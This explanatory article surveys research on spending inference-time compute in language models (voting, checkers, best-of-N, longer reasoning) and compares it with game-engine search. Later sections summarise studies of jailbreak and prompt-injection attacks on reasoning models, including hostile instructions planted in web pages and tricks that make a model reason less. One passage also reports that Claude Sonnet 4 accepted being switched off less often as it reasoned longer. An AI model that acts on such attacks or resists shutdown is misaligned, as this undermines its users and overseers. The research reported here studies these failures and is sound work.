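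The errors recur even though the answers don't influence one another. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 500 competition maths problems that a small Llama model had attempted 256 times each in five separate sessions. The model's success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions. Its answers to each problem have a nearly fixed distribution, so a vote over more answers only shows more clearly which one is most common.

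When a problem has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. In Bay and Yearick's data, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but voting got 45% right because the wrong attempts were often split among different answers. Single answers were right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% after about 64 attempts and then hardly improved, although at least one of the 256 attempts was right for 88% of the problems.

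Majority voting resembles the averaging in Monte Carlo tree search, but a tree search moves on to new positions, where the cause of an error may be absent. In a vote, the model starts again from the same question each time, without using its earlier answers to decide what to try next.

### Gains and losses from voting

Voting became popular because it worked very well on the models of its time. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had Google's PaLM model write out its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4% with a vote among 40. Their method, which they called self-consistency, compares repeated answers to one question, unlike the consistency checks on chess engines.

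More votes can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A single answer per question gives 62.5% accuracy, a majority vote of three gives 64.6%, and a vote of 25 gives 57.7%. Accuracy then falls towards 50%, because a few votes bring the easy half close to 100% while the hard half keeps falling towards zero. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that when GPT-3.5 judged 500 factual claims, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew from 2 to 1,000. On one of the hard claims, the model gave the right answer 34% of the time and the same wrong answer 56% of the time.

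Later work confirms that voting has limits. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively.

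These figures are compatible because the chance of a correct answer rose sharply on a few questions, by up to 66 or 70 percentage points, and fell by less on many others. It falls in the same way on the 30 hard questions in the worked example. The models seldom answered the questions in this larger group correctly even before voting, so it would be misleading to say that voting turned most of the right answers into wrong ones.

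Stronger models make fewer errors, so voting has less to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that on modern models the gains from voting level off early, and that in some configurations accuracy falls with many samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models that write long chains of reasoning with models that don't. On competition maths, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. This added about 1.1 percentage points for the first group, which was already close to 100%, and 3.5 for the second. Voting therefore still helps, though most of the errors remain.

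Althoubi tested seven voting methods that gave more weight to answers that seemed more confident, on eight models and five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote by a statistically reliable margin. The weighted and majority votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that varying the prompts did not help in a maths competition for AI systems. Each voter received a different instruction, such as to try small cases first or to work backwards, because different approaches to a problem might lead to different mistakes.

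Mixing models helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the success rates of a Llama model and a Gemma model on individual maths problems had a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the attempts between the two models increased the chance of getting at least one right answer by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been unrelated.

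### How much does agreement prove?

In the worked example, repeated agreement would be a poor guide to whether an answer is right, although people who use a model often treat it as one. When each answer is chosen by a vote among 25 samples, the model gives nearly the same 100 answers every time, and about 30 of them are wrong.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found something similar with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond. Each test sampled 50 answers to one question. In 77% of the tests, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those tests. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its majority answers were slightly less accurate (48% compared with 52%).

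The data came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions, using known model versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, and the two models were equally accurate.

GPT-4.1 is an old model and GPQA is a hard test for it, so the 48% doesn't apply generally. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested newer models on legal documents. When a model gave the same answer all 12 times, that answer was right 86% of the time for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 89% for Terra and 92% for Sonnet. A fourth system, Jev, gave unanimous answers most often, but only 80% of them were right.

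Agreement is useful evidence on some tasks, but it can't identify the errors that a model makes every time, which can be a large share of the total. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested language models as judges on variants of the same items, for example with reworded questions or reordered options. The judges were wrong in only about 9% of 23,170 cases, but 60% of those errors were highly consistent, so a filter that accepted only consistent judgements would let most of the errors through. In more than three-quarters of the consistent errors, the judge gave the same wrong answer to all three variants.

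### Selection by a checker

A checker accepts or rejects each answer separately, so a right answer doesn't have to be common to be accepted. If the answer is a program, the checker may be a set of unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For other tasks, the checker is often another language model.

Using a checker to select an answer is closer to how an engine chooses a move. The language model generates candidates, as the policy prior does, and the checker scores them, as the evaluator does. Independent sampling produces an answer with probability 0.001 about once in 1,000 attempts, whereas the search in the earlier PUCT example needed 360,000 visits to try a move with that prior. But the checker scores finished answers, so searching beyond them can't correct its mistakes.

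Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The procedure returns the first answer that the checker accepts. Right answers make up p of all answers and accepted wrong ones make up (1 − p)f, so the accuracy among accepted answers is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, this is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.045), or 69%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of answers drawn, so drawing more only makes it more likely that the checker accepts at least one.

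| Answers drawn | Returns a right answer, f = 5% | Returns a right answer, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 55% | 65% |
| 25 | 68% | 93% |
| 100 | 69% | over 99.9% |

The imperfect checker does almost as well as the exact one for the first few draws, so a small experiment can make it look better than it is. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

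Real checkers also reject some right answers. In an example from Iyengar, an AI agent solved 32.5% of a set of real software problems with one attempt at each. When a language model checked the attempts and discarded those it rated more likely wrong than right, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because some of the discarded attempts were correct and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

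Accepted answers are also less likely to be right when the question is hard. If the chance that a sampled answer is right is 1% instead of 10%, and the checker still accepts 5% of wrong answers, only 17% of accepted answers are right. A program that keeps sampling until the checker accepts something solves the easy questions first, so later acceptances come increasingly from hard questions and are more often wrong.

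Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed its ordinary unit tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find out which of those programs worked. The share of accepted programs that were wrong increased with the number of attempts. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

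Iyengar presents later results on the same tasks as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that were accepted. Iyengar's share was 1.5% for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% for GPT-4o. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, though they seem to show the opposite. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be right, compared with 97% of the strong one's. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but tests catch a smaller share of them, so f has to be measured again whenever the model changes.

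Checking each answer twice would help a lot if the two checks erred independently. A checker that wrongly accepts 5% of wrong answers would accept only 0.25% of them twice, and accuracy in the example would rise from 69% to 98%. But checkers share errors too. Iyengar studied how eight language-model judges graded answers to competition maths problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one changed the final success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine verdicts raised it by as much as 4.8 points.

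### When selection exploits the checker

Many systems sample N answers and return the one with the highest score instead of the first acceptable one, a method called best-of-N. The scores usually come from a reward model, a network trained to rate answers, often on examples of human preferences. The results can get worse as N grows because choosing the highest score favors answers that the reward model overrates, much as minimax carries the largest evaluation error to the top of the tree.

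For example, suppose the model is right 60% of the time, but one answer in 100 is a wrong one that the reward model rates above everything else. With a single answer, that flaw hardly matters. Best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever one is among the N samples, so its accuracy can't exceed 0.99^N, the chance that none is. That limit is 85% for 16 answers, 37% for 100 and 0.6% for 512. Choosing the top-rated answer therefore selects for the reward model's worst errors, even though nobody has trained an adversary to find them.

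Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N can deteriorate in this way once N passes a threshold, and observed it in experiments. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline with a small Llama model and a public reward model:

| Questions | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Best with correction | N = 512 with correction |
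|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The correction lowers the scores of unusual answers. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal signals on the language model's typical answers to grade-school maths problems. When this network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the reward model's score is less trustworthy and the method subtracts a penalty.

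This prevented most of the decline on GSM8K but only part of it on BBH-Hard. On BBH-Hard, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model did better still, with 22.1% at N = 512, so using the reward model's scores made the selection worse. Huang and colleagues proposed a different method, which limits how far the selection can depart from the language model's ordinary answers. They proved that its performance doesn't deteriorate as N grows, but the reward model's errors still limit how good the result can be.

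Some checkers don't break down at practical numbers of samples. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested best-of-N on image generation, using a model that can interpret images to choose among the candidates. Over all 398 prompts, accuracy was still rising at 32 images per prompt. On the hard prompts, it rose until about 120 images and then stayed flat. Accuracy declined only on prompts with new kinds of object, by 0.6 percentage points between 20 and 32 images. An error that occurs once in 10,000 images would rarely appear in pools this small, so the result doesn't show what would happen with thousands of images.

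### Exact checkers

When the checker never accepts a wrong answer, f is zero and every accepted answer is right. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers such as Lean as the main example. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The program rejects an argument with a gap in it, no matter how persuasive the argument is or how often the model repeats it.

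Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts and makes the same mistake in all the others. A vote would almost certainly choose the mistake. With Lean as the checker, 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including a valid proof, and the 29,997 or so failures only waste compute. If the checker wrongly rejects some valid proofs, for instance because they take too long to check, the model needs more attempts, but the accepted proofs are no less reliable. Exact checking also removes contradictions, because Lean can't accept proofs of both a statement and its negation unless its logic or core program has a flaw.

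An exact checker removes the need to estimate whether a language model's answer is right, just as checkmate removes a chess engine's need to evaluate the position. Neither helps if the search never reaches the right answer. In Iyengar's data, a Llama model attempted 128 competition maths problems 10,000 times each. Majority voting got about 43% of them right, but the model produced the right answer at least once for 98%, so an exact checker could have raised the score to 98%.

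That 98% is an upper limit, because the researchers identified the right answers from an answer key. Without one, the model would have to write a formal proof of each answer, which it might manage much less often than it guesses the right number. Someone also has to translate the question into Lean correctly, because Lean checks only that the proof proves the formal statement. If the translation leaves out a condition, the model may prove an easier theorem, and drawing more samples makes this more likely. Most everyday questions, such as whether a summary is fair or a medical answer is sound, have no exact checker.

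## Does longer reasoning make language models more consistent?

A reasoning model uses its extra computation on a single answer, rather than starting afresh for each of many answers as in voting or sampling. It first writes a long series of steps, each of which can build on or correct earlier ones. In many tests, models that reasoned for longer were harder to mislead. But longer reasoning made some models less accurate on easy questions, and it helps much less with images than with text. The comparison with game engines is only partly valid, because no exact rules ensure that a model's steps are sound.

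### One line of reasoning instead of a tree

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes one pass through the network and then becomes part of the input for the next pass. A longer chain of reasoning therefore gives the model more computation and a place to store intermediate results, such as the digit to carry in a sum. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way, and users can often choose an effort level or a token limit.

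*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists samples, reasoning steps, search depth, verification rounds and tool calls as ways to spend inference-time compute. Reasoning tokens are the closest equivalent to an engine's node count, but adding more does not help indefinitely. *s1* (2025) compared several ways of controlling the length of reasoning and found that either accuracy eventually levelled off or the model could not be made to reason for longer.

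A chain of reasoning can look like a search. In a logic puzzle, a model may assume that Anna lives in the first house, find a contradiction, and go back to try the second. But Monte Carlo tree search comes with guarantees that written reasoning lacks:

| | Monte Carlo tree search | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Next steps | The rules give every legal move | The network writes one continuation, which may be invalid |
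| Neglected options | A growing bonus eventually leads the search to them | The model may never return to them |
| Combining results | A fixed formula updates the averages | The network judges which results to trust |
| Stopping | The end of the game gives an exact result | The model decides that it has finished, or runs out of tokens |

Invalid steps matter because errors accumulate. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never notices a mistake, the whole chain is right only 37% of the time. Finding and repairing half of its mistakes raises this to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. Extra reasoning can therefore help a great deal when the model uses it to find mistakes. Systematic errors are the hardest to find this way, because the same network makes and checks each step.

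### Resistance to misleading input

The best evidence that longer reasoning helps comes from attempts to make models fail. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on inputs that an attacker partly controlled. In one group of tasks, the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to a maths problem. With one method of attack, for any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the success rate of the attack tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer. Most other tests with a clear right answer showed a similar decline. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, so the improvement came from the reasoning itself.

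Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were testing. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Level of reasoning | Average attempts per success | Success rate per attempt | Success rate of prompts from the other levels |
|---|---|---|---|
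| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | about 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | about 6% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | about 6% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | about 6% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | about 4% | 19% |

Attempts succeeded about half as often at the highest level as at the lowest, but the three middle levels are too close to rank. If attempts succeed independently, an average over 20 successes has a standard error of about 3.5 at those levels, much larger than the differences between them. The last column probably makes the highest level look slightly better than it is, because the prompts that had succeeded at that level were tried at all the others but not retried there.

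Halving the success rate matters if an attacker has only a few attempts. At the highest reasoning level, however, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. More search similarly made the cyclic exploit against KataGo win less often, but the exploit still worked.

Zaremba and colleagues also describe cases where more reasoning did not help, or helped only after a certain point. For example, if the attacker wants the right answer multiplied by seven, the model first has to solve the problem. A little more reasoning therefore makes the attack more likely to succeed, and the success rate falls only when the model reasons for even longer. More reasoning also did not lower success rates for ambiguous requests, which ask for information that is harmful in some circumstances and acceptable in others. The researchers attribute this mainly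 to unclear rules. An attacker can also sometimes get a model to reason less, which removes the protection that longer reasoning provides.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, models that reasoned for longer became less robust.

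The benefit also depends on what the model has learned. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust. Its explanation is that reasoning helps more when the parts of a misleading input resemble the training data. If so, training on such inputs would both make the model more robust at every level of reasoning and increase the benefit of each further step. KataGo's retraining on ring positions clearly brought only the first benefit.

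### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, included as many as five irrelevant pieces of Python code or statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had, which was always two.

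With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. When the researchers raised its reasoning budget, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed stable with the statements and improved with the code. In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer, returned to the irrelevant details, and then got the question wrong.

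The largest decline appeared when the researchers set no reasoning budget, took five answers from each model to every question and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant statements, about 70% of DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right, compared with 30% of its longest. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, because an early mistake could make a model both write more and answer wrongly. R1 showed no such decline when the researchers set the budget. Claude's decline is better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, since it also appeared when only the requested budget changed.

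Some of the errors were systematic. The researchers wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, they mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 recognised the birthday puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution, doing worse with larger reasoning budgets. o3 did better when irrelevant statements made the puzzle harder to recognise. A familiar feature misled the models across a class of questions, much as rings of stones mislead Go networks.

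In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours studied was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer about the same information, its predictions got worse. They depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predicted the grades poorly. Giving the model 8 or 16 examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

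Answers can also change with the reasoning budget when a question has no agreed right answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being switched off, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% as the model reasoned for longer. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed little change or no clear trend.

These results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but they don't show how often, because Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to find such failures. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle these questions well.

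### Bias and variance

To judge what extra computation can correct, it helps to separate errors that a model repeats from errors that vary between attempts. Statisticians call the first kind bias and the second variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is p, so the bias is 1 − p, the distance from a perfect score. The variance of the score is p(1 − p). The two parts add up to the error rate:

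(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

The table applies this to the 100 questions in the earlier voting example, where the model was right 70% of the time on 70 questions and 30% of the time on the other 30.

| | Expected errors | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 42 | 21 | 21 | 50% |
| Vote among 25 answers | 30.7 | 29.0 | 1.7 | 6% |

Voting removes nearly all the variance but increases the bias, because it turns frequent mistakes into constant ones. Half of the original error was variance, but voting reduced the total error by only about a quarter. So even when variance makes up a large share of the error, repeated sampling may not correct that large a share.

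In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this share for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions and real software problems, and they generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic version of the formula, but the squared version gave similar results.

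Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. These questions tended to be harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up considerably more of the error in the longer half.

The difference between the two halves doesn't show that longer reasoning makes models less consistent. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, variance made up a smaller share of the error, although this effect was much weaker than that difference. The two results are compatible if an unusually long chain is often a sign that the model is struggling. A model that has taken far longer than usual over a question is more likely to give a different answer on a second attempt, but a lower budget wouldn't necessarily have made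 it more consistent.

The share can also mislead when the total error changes. If improving a model cuts bias² from 20 to 10 and variance from 20 to 15, variance rises from 50% to 60% of the error even though both have fallen. Hägele and colleagues' results thus describe the kind of error that remains and do not by themselves show that a model has become less reliable.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent from one attempt to the next. On the hardest questions, their errors varied as much as those of smaller models or more, though this trend was noisy. A stronger model's few errors on easy questions may therefore be the hardest to correct by asking again.

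### Direct tests of consistency

Repeating one question measures variance. To find bias without knowing the right answer, researchers can compare a model's answers to related questions, as they do with chess engines. Fluri and colleagues did this in 2023 with forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, using four checks:

- Negation: the probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 1.
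- Paraphrasing: a reworded question should get the same probability.
- Monotonicity: a forecast of a world record, for instance, should never get worse from one year to a later one.
- Bayes' rule: for two events A and B, P(A | B) · P(B) should equal P(B | A) · P(A), since both are the probability that A and B both happen.

The table shows how often each model violated the checks by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, GPT-4 was told to write the opposite question and answer both together.

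| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | – |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The rates for Bayes' rule look especially bad partly because the researchers measured violations by taking the square root of the difference between the two sides. A difference of only 0.04 was therefore enough to reach the threshold.

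The researchers already used the median of several answers to reduce randomness. When they repeatedly asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo exactly the same question, they found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. Most contradictions came from the wording of the questions or the relation between them, which repeated sampling cannot correct.

Answering both questions together reduced GPT-4's negation failures from about 19 to 5 out of 175, but it did not make the other forecasts more consistent. Failures on paraphrasing and Bayes' rule rose by only about five cases each, which may be due to chance. As with the matched move order in Stockfish, a change aimed at one check can remove contradictions without improving the underlying judgement.

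Both models wrote out some reasoning before each forecast, but Fluri and colleagues did not vary its length. Hu, Cao, Wang and Song did not vary it either in *Beyond Accuracy*, which asked six language models to evaluate chess positions and transformed copies of them. When the copy was rotated by 180 degrees, no model gave the two positions values within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs. In 1,324 answers, a model called a legal rotated position illegal, and 818 of these answers claimed that one side had more than one king.

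Reflecting the board from left to right caused less trouble. DeepSeek Chat gave values within three pawns of each other for 76% of these pairs, and GPT-5.1 for 73%. Rotation changes the text describing the position more than reflection does, because it also reverses the order of the rows, so the models seem to have misread many of the rotated boards before evaluating them. The positions were also unusual, because the researchers made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. That alone does not explain the rejections, since the models rejected far fewer of the same positions before rotation.

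Only one of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned before answering, and it was not among the most consistent. Excluding rotations, its two values differed by more than three pawns in 39.6% of comparable pairs, compared with 13% to 17% for the four most consistent models. It also often claimed a forced checkmate where a short Stockfish search found none. The models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that reasoning made it worse. Researchers would have to test the same model with and without reasoning to isolate the effect.

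### Simple questions and images

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did vary reasoning effort. It tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people can easily answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in groups of four close variants, building each group from a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong in four attempts. The models therefore probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions.

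The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants, their average score was 85.8%. None of the five failed any group completely, so at least some of the errors came from using an ability unreliably rather than from lacking it.

Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning improved results on them far less than on text and symbolic tasks. This is probably because a model can check a sum by working through it again, but if it has miscounted the mugs in a picture, reasoning about the wrong number won't correct it unless the model looks at the picture again and sees it differently.

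Models can still fail most visual tasks at very high reasoning effort. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models at their highest effort settings on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 tasks (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. The study did not compare effort levels, so the models might have done worse with less reasoning. The models tended to solve different tasks, so they did not all share the same limits.

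Other visual errors recur across models from different developers. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of a library shelf with gaps between the books and asks whether two more books would fit. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrongly said on all three attempts that there was too little space. Elorian, which helped build the test, chose this and similar cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are.

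### How far does the comparison with game engines hold?

In a reasoning model, the same network reads the question, proposes each step, judges whether the step is sound and decides when to stop. A game engine's network also both suggests moves and judges positions, but the engine's program keeps track of the board, so KataGo may misjudge a ring of stones but still has every stone in the right place. A language model can misread the board itself, and all its later reasoning is then about the wrong position.

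The comparison is most useful for predicting which errors extra computation will correct. A small search corrects KataGo's early passing, and reasoning can likewise correct an arithmetic slip if a later step exposes a contradiction. Search is less effective at correcting errors involving rings of stones, as is reasoning when every step relies on the same misreading or false assumption.

For Leela and KataGo, we can roughly estimate how fast failures decline with each tenfold increase in search, but we have no such rate for a language model's contradictions. Zaremba and colleagues' five levels of reasoning are settings they requested from the model, and these don't correspond to equal multiples of computation. Gema and colleagues found that requesting a larger budget lengthened the reasoning only modestly.

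Developers can give a language model an explicit search. *Beyond Accuracy* describes work by Schultz and colleagues, who combined language models with tree search in chess, Connect Four and Hex. In some versions an outside program ran the search, and in others the model wrote out the tree as text. Both methods improved play, and in chess they reached grandmaster level. But these games have exact rules and results, so the success doesn't show that tree search would help as much with a question about history or a medical report.

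A reasoning model also has an advantage over a game engine, whose search can draw only on the rules, its evaluator and any stored tables. The model can run a program, look up a source or measure part of an image, and each of these can contradict its first impression. In the grades task, real examples corrected an error that further reasoning had made worse. These outside checks are closer to the exact results at the end of a game than to a larger search with the same evaluator.

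Using more tools doesn't guarantee better answers, though. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models code and image tools to answer 161 questions about scientific images, and ran each question three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol, but they scored almost the same, 60% and 59%. Since these are different models, the result doesn't show how extra calls would affect either one. It is consistent, however, with a limit that applies to any tool, which is that a model can choose the wrong object in an image and get an accurate measurement of it.

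Outside information can also be false or hostile. In one test by Zaremba and colleagues, a model looked for an answer on web pages where an attacker had added instructions. Longer reasoning reduced the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings. A chess engine doesn't face this risk during a search, because its opponent can change the position but not the rules the engine uses to examine it.
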